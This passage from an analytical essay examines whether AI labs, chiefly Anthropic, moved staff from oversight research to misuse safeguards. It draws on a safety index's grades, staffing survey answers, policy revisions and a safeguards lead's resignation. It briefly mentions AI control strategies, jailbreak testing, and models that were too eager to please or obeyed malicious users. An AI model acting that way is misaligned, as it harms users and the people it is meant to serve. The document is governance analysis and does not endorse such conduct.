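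Oversight research falls under existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling models that match or exceed human abilities. Each of the five companies got its lowest grade, or tied its lowest, in this domain. The reviewers gave low grades because they found no credible strategy for controlling very powerful AI, and several thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards models that improve themselves. They did not cite neglect of oversight in favour of product safeguards as a reason. The three leading companies scored above the rest here because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

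The reviewers also counted Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as a constructive attempt at existential safety. A company could therefore move researchers from oversight to misuse classifiers and still get credit in the same domain.

A company's overall grade might barely change even if its oversight research collapsed. The grade is the average of the six domain scores, and technical safety research is one of four indicators in its domain. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, but with equal weights, technical safety research would make up one twenty-fourth of the total. A company that fell from an A (4.0) to an F (0) on that indicator would lose about 0.17 points overall. Anthropic's 2.66 would become 2.49, which is still a C+ and ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. If the same company used the freed staff to make its models more resistant to misuse, it could regain some of those points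 in the current harms domain.

The technical research indicator is also broad. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities as well as oversight and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), so a company that published fewer oversight papers and more capability tests might get the same grade.

Some indicators have little to do with how a company protects its models. One is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The grades therefore partly reflect agreement with the institute's own position.

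### The survey question that almost nobody answered

The institute asked companies for figures that would settle much of the displacement question. In an April 2026 survey, it asked them to describe each technical safety team and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as classifiers and jailbreak prevention, from forward-looking research. It also asked how many full-time technical staff each team had, with each person counted only once.

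Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said how many people it employed on safety, reporting more than ten in a Safety Center that works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including several on alignment and interpretability. Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams, and Meta also named its teams. None of these three companies gave staff numbers.

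The institute publishes the index about twice a year, so regular answers would soon show how staffing was changing. If a company reported 30 safeguards staff and 40 oversight staff in one edition, then 90 and 40 in the next, outsiders would know that safeguards had grown while oversight stayed the same size. If the second pair were 90 and 25, they would know that oversight had lost people, but not where those people had gone.

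A list of team names can't do this, and it goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's answer included its Preparedness team, which the company dissolved in late July, the same month the index came out. The evidence also predates the launch of Claude Fable 5, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's November reassignments.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose and can't verify their claims, so it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Anthropic got its best grade for sharing information, and that openness may have helped it in other domains.

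### Rating documents and testing models

SaferAI, a research non-profit that specialises in risk management, ranks companies on their published safety frameworks. Its method has four parts:

- whether the company looks for risks systematically;
- whether it turns the risk it will accept into measurable thresholds;
- whether it describes adequate protections, including safeguards on deployed models and continuing monitoring;
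- whether it makes someone responsible, with independent oversight.

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but its own panel set the grades. The reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in that domain. They complained that companies rarely define thresholds in numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

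Reviewers who rate a company's documents will notice when it rewrites a promise, but they could easily miss a change in who does the work it describes. Anthropic, for example, could reassign 100 engineers without changing its policy. A company with five safety staff could also publish an excellent framework and be rated well for it until someone checked whether the company had carried it out.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models directly. It can find out how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, which is better evidence of their strength than a company's own description. But the results don't show whether stronger safeguards came from a larger team. If a jailbreak that took 10 hours one year takes 50 the next (invented figures), the company may have tripled its safeguards team, or the same few people may have found a better design.

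OpenAI also said in its survey answers that the British and American government testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, though it named the UK institute among the evaluators that had independently published work on its models.

### Reactions to version 3.0

Changes to published policy are much easier to see than changes in staffing, and outside reviewers commented extensively when, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back inadequately protected models. The index panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

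In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the panel, went further and accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Karnofsky had rejected that reading of Anthropic's policy in February, writing that the revision gave the company more flexibility and did not mean it would go ahead whatever the risk. Both descriptions are partly right, since Anthropic had allowed itself to proceed in circumstances where it once said it would stop, but had not said it would proceed.

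Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, were more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first they reacted rather negatively because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new risk reports and the Roadmap of safety goals. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because the old policy let it lower its protections if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones.

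Williams and Freund also repeated Anthropic's argument that the old policy's burdensome requirements discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. Karnofsky had described the same pressure from inside the company, so GovAI's analysis doesn't independently confirm it. But Anthropic was admitting something against its own interest, which makes the claim more believable. The pressure also means that any outside reviewer who judged Anthropic's priorities by which thresholds it had declared crossed was relying on declarations the company had reasons to avoid.

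One change they describe directly affects oversight. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case on misalignment and set a much higher threshold for automated research, but it retained its commitment to maintain the ASL-3 protections. The company has now firmly promised more work on safeguards than on oversight.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals at relatively low cost. Of the outside reviewers' proposals, this one would do the most to protect oversight research, provided Anthropic set a separate minimum for each area. Anthropic could meet a single minimum for all safety work by hiring fraud analysts instead of oversight researchers.

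### The dispute over broken promises

Other critics cared more about whether Anthropic had kept its word than whether the new policy was better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, collected many of their arguments in April 2026. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had told him that the old policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

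Another LessWrong critic, who writes as aysja, objected to presenting the change as a natural update to a document Anthropic had always expected to revise. Readers had expected Anthropic to adjust the protections as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to stop.

Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and would never have agreed to revise only the details. He accepted that the claim that people had made important decisions based on the old promise was probably partly true, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen. He also wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

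Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded in an exchange that thezvi reproduces that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. He thought the belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. If he is right, the policy may have influenced where safety researchers worked before anyone at Anthropic assigned them to a team. Some might otherwise have studied oversight at a university or non-profit, or worked on products at another company.

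Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and gave it credit for saying so before it had to. He also worried that without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic would invest too little in precautions, because a list of aspirations creates less pressure. The company's later red-teaming work is some evidence against his worry for misuse. The worry looks more plausible for alignment, where Anthropic retired a goal in October, although it had practical reasons.

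### What Anthropic offered as evidence of its priorities

In the autumn, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its stated concern for safety. The list included version 3.0 and the company's heavy spending on computing to speed up its own AI research. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had helped safety and cost the company money, which thezvi reproduced and discussed.

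Strong biological safeguards were near the top of Amodei's list. He wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. He also wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Most of the other items concerned legislation, export controls and restrictions on customers. None was a project in oversight research, although he included the company's long reports on the risks of its models.

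Amodei was listing things that had cost Anthropic business, and a blocked customer is a much more obvious cost than an alignment researcher's salary, so his list doesn't show that he values oversight less. But companies that want to prove they take safety seriously may find safeguards more useful than oversight research, because customers and competitors can see them. Outsiders can't see that a company has failed to run an oversight experiment, so they can't complain about it.

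Mowshowitz thought the sacrifices were real but suspected that circumstances had forced some of them. He judged Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. In a later review of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he objected that Anthropic's best practices remained "woefully inadequate" for the much more powerful models it was trying to build.

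### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Sharma would be especially well placed to judge displacement, because he studied sycophancy before leading the classifier work and then the Safeguards Research Team. He announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as writing that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

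He didn't say in that passage what the pressures were, and he wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. The Decoder connected his departure with Anthropic's growing commercial ambitions and military work, but that is the outlet's interpretation. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, quotes his warning about interconnected crises that went beyond AI and bioweapons. In the passage quoted by Business Today (2026), he wrote that humanity's wisdom would have to keep up with its growing powers.

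Sharma doesn't say in any of these passages that safeguards had taken people from oversight research, or that Anthropic should have divided its safety staff differently. He had previously researched sycophancy, so he may have grown tired of filters, but he could as easily have thought the filters had too few staff. His letter came 15 days before version 3.0 of the policy. He may well have known about the new version, since drafts had been circulating inside Anthropic for months, but he doesn't mention it in the quoted passages.

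Fortune (2026) discussed Sharma's resignation alongside those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. Leike's complaint about products was much more specific than Sharma's, and it concerned how much OpenAI cared about safety overall, so treating the two as witnesses to the same problem would be a mistake.

### Who thought companies divided safety effort wrongly

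The table sorts the main outside judgements, including some by critics of Anthropic's staffing and safeguards discussed earlier.

| Reviewer | Are safeguards too weak? | Is there too little safety effort overall? | Is the effort wrongly divided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute panel | Yes, at most companies | Yes at xAI, which it told to build a substantial safety team | Partly: Anthropic should take prevention as seriously as detection |
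| FAR.AI | Yes, at some companies and in some fields | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Williams and Freund | Concerned about future models | Suggested minimum staffing or investment | No view given |
| thezvi | Mostly adequate today, inadequate for what is coming | Feared too little investment | No view given |
| Commenter on the 2025 recruitment post | Thought misuse closer to solved | No view given | Yes: too much on misuse, too little on misalignment |
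| Heidy Khlaaf | Concerned about current harms | No view given | Yes: too much on future catastrophes |

The critics in the last column disagree about what companies should do instead. The commenter would move staff from work on misuse to work on misalignment, while Khlaaf would move them towards work on the harm that AI already causes.

The index panel's advice to Anthropic might even favour safeguards. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because finding a problem doesn't prevent it, and because researchers who focus on a model's internals ignore the setting in which people use it. A reviewer also criticised reliance on alignment, arguing that some of the worst harms so far came from models that were too eager to please or obeyed malicious users. A company that took this advice might well move staff from research on models to protections around them.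 The panel's low grade for existential safety and its advice on prevention could therefore give a company conflicting incentives.

Habryka estimated, without much confidence, that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans based on evaluations and conditional commitments. He would have preferred a direct campaign for governments to slow AI down. Someone at METR replied that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. Another commenter then named 14 METR employees who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably have worked on something related otherwise. As with Anthropic's safeguards researchers, the number depends on whether one counts by people's previous jobs or by what they would otherwise have done.

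Among outside reviewers, evaluators embedded in the companies would be best placed to check staffing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give such evaluators employee-like access, which could let them see who works on which team and who has moved. But thezvi reports that the access has fallen short of the promise, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property and find full access expensive and inconvenient. A count of safety staff by team would reveal far less intellectual property than access to a model's training data, so companies could share the count even if they kept other restrictions.
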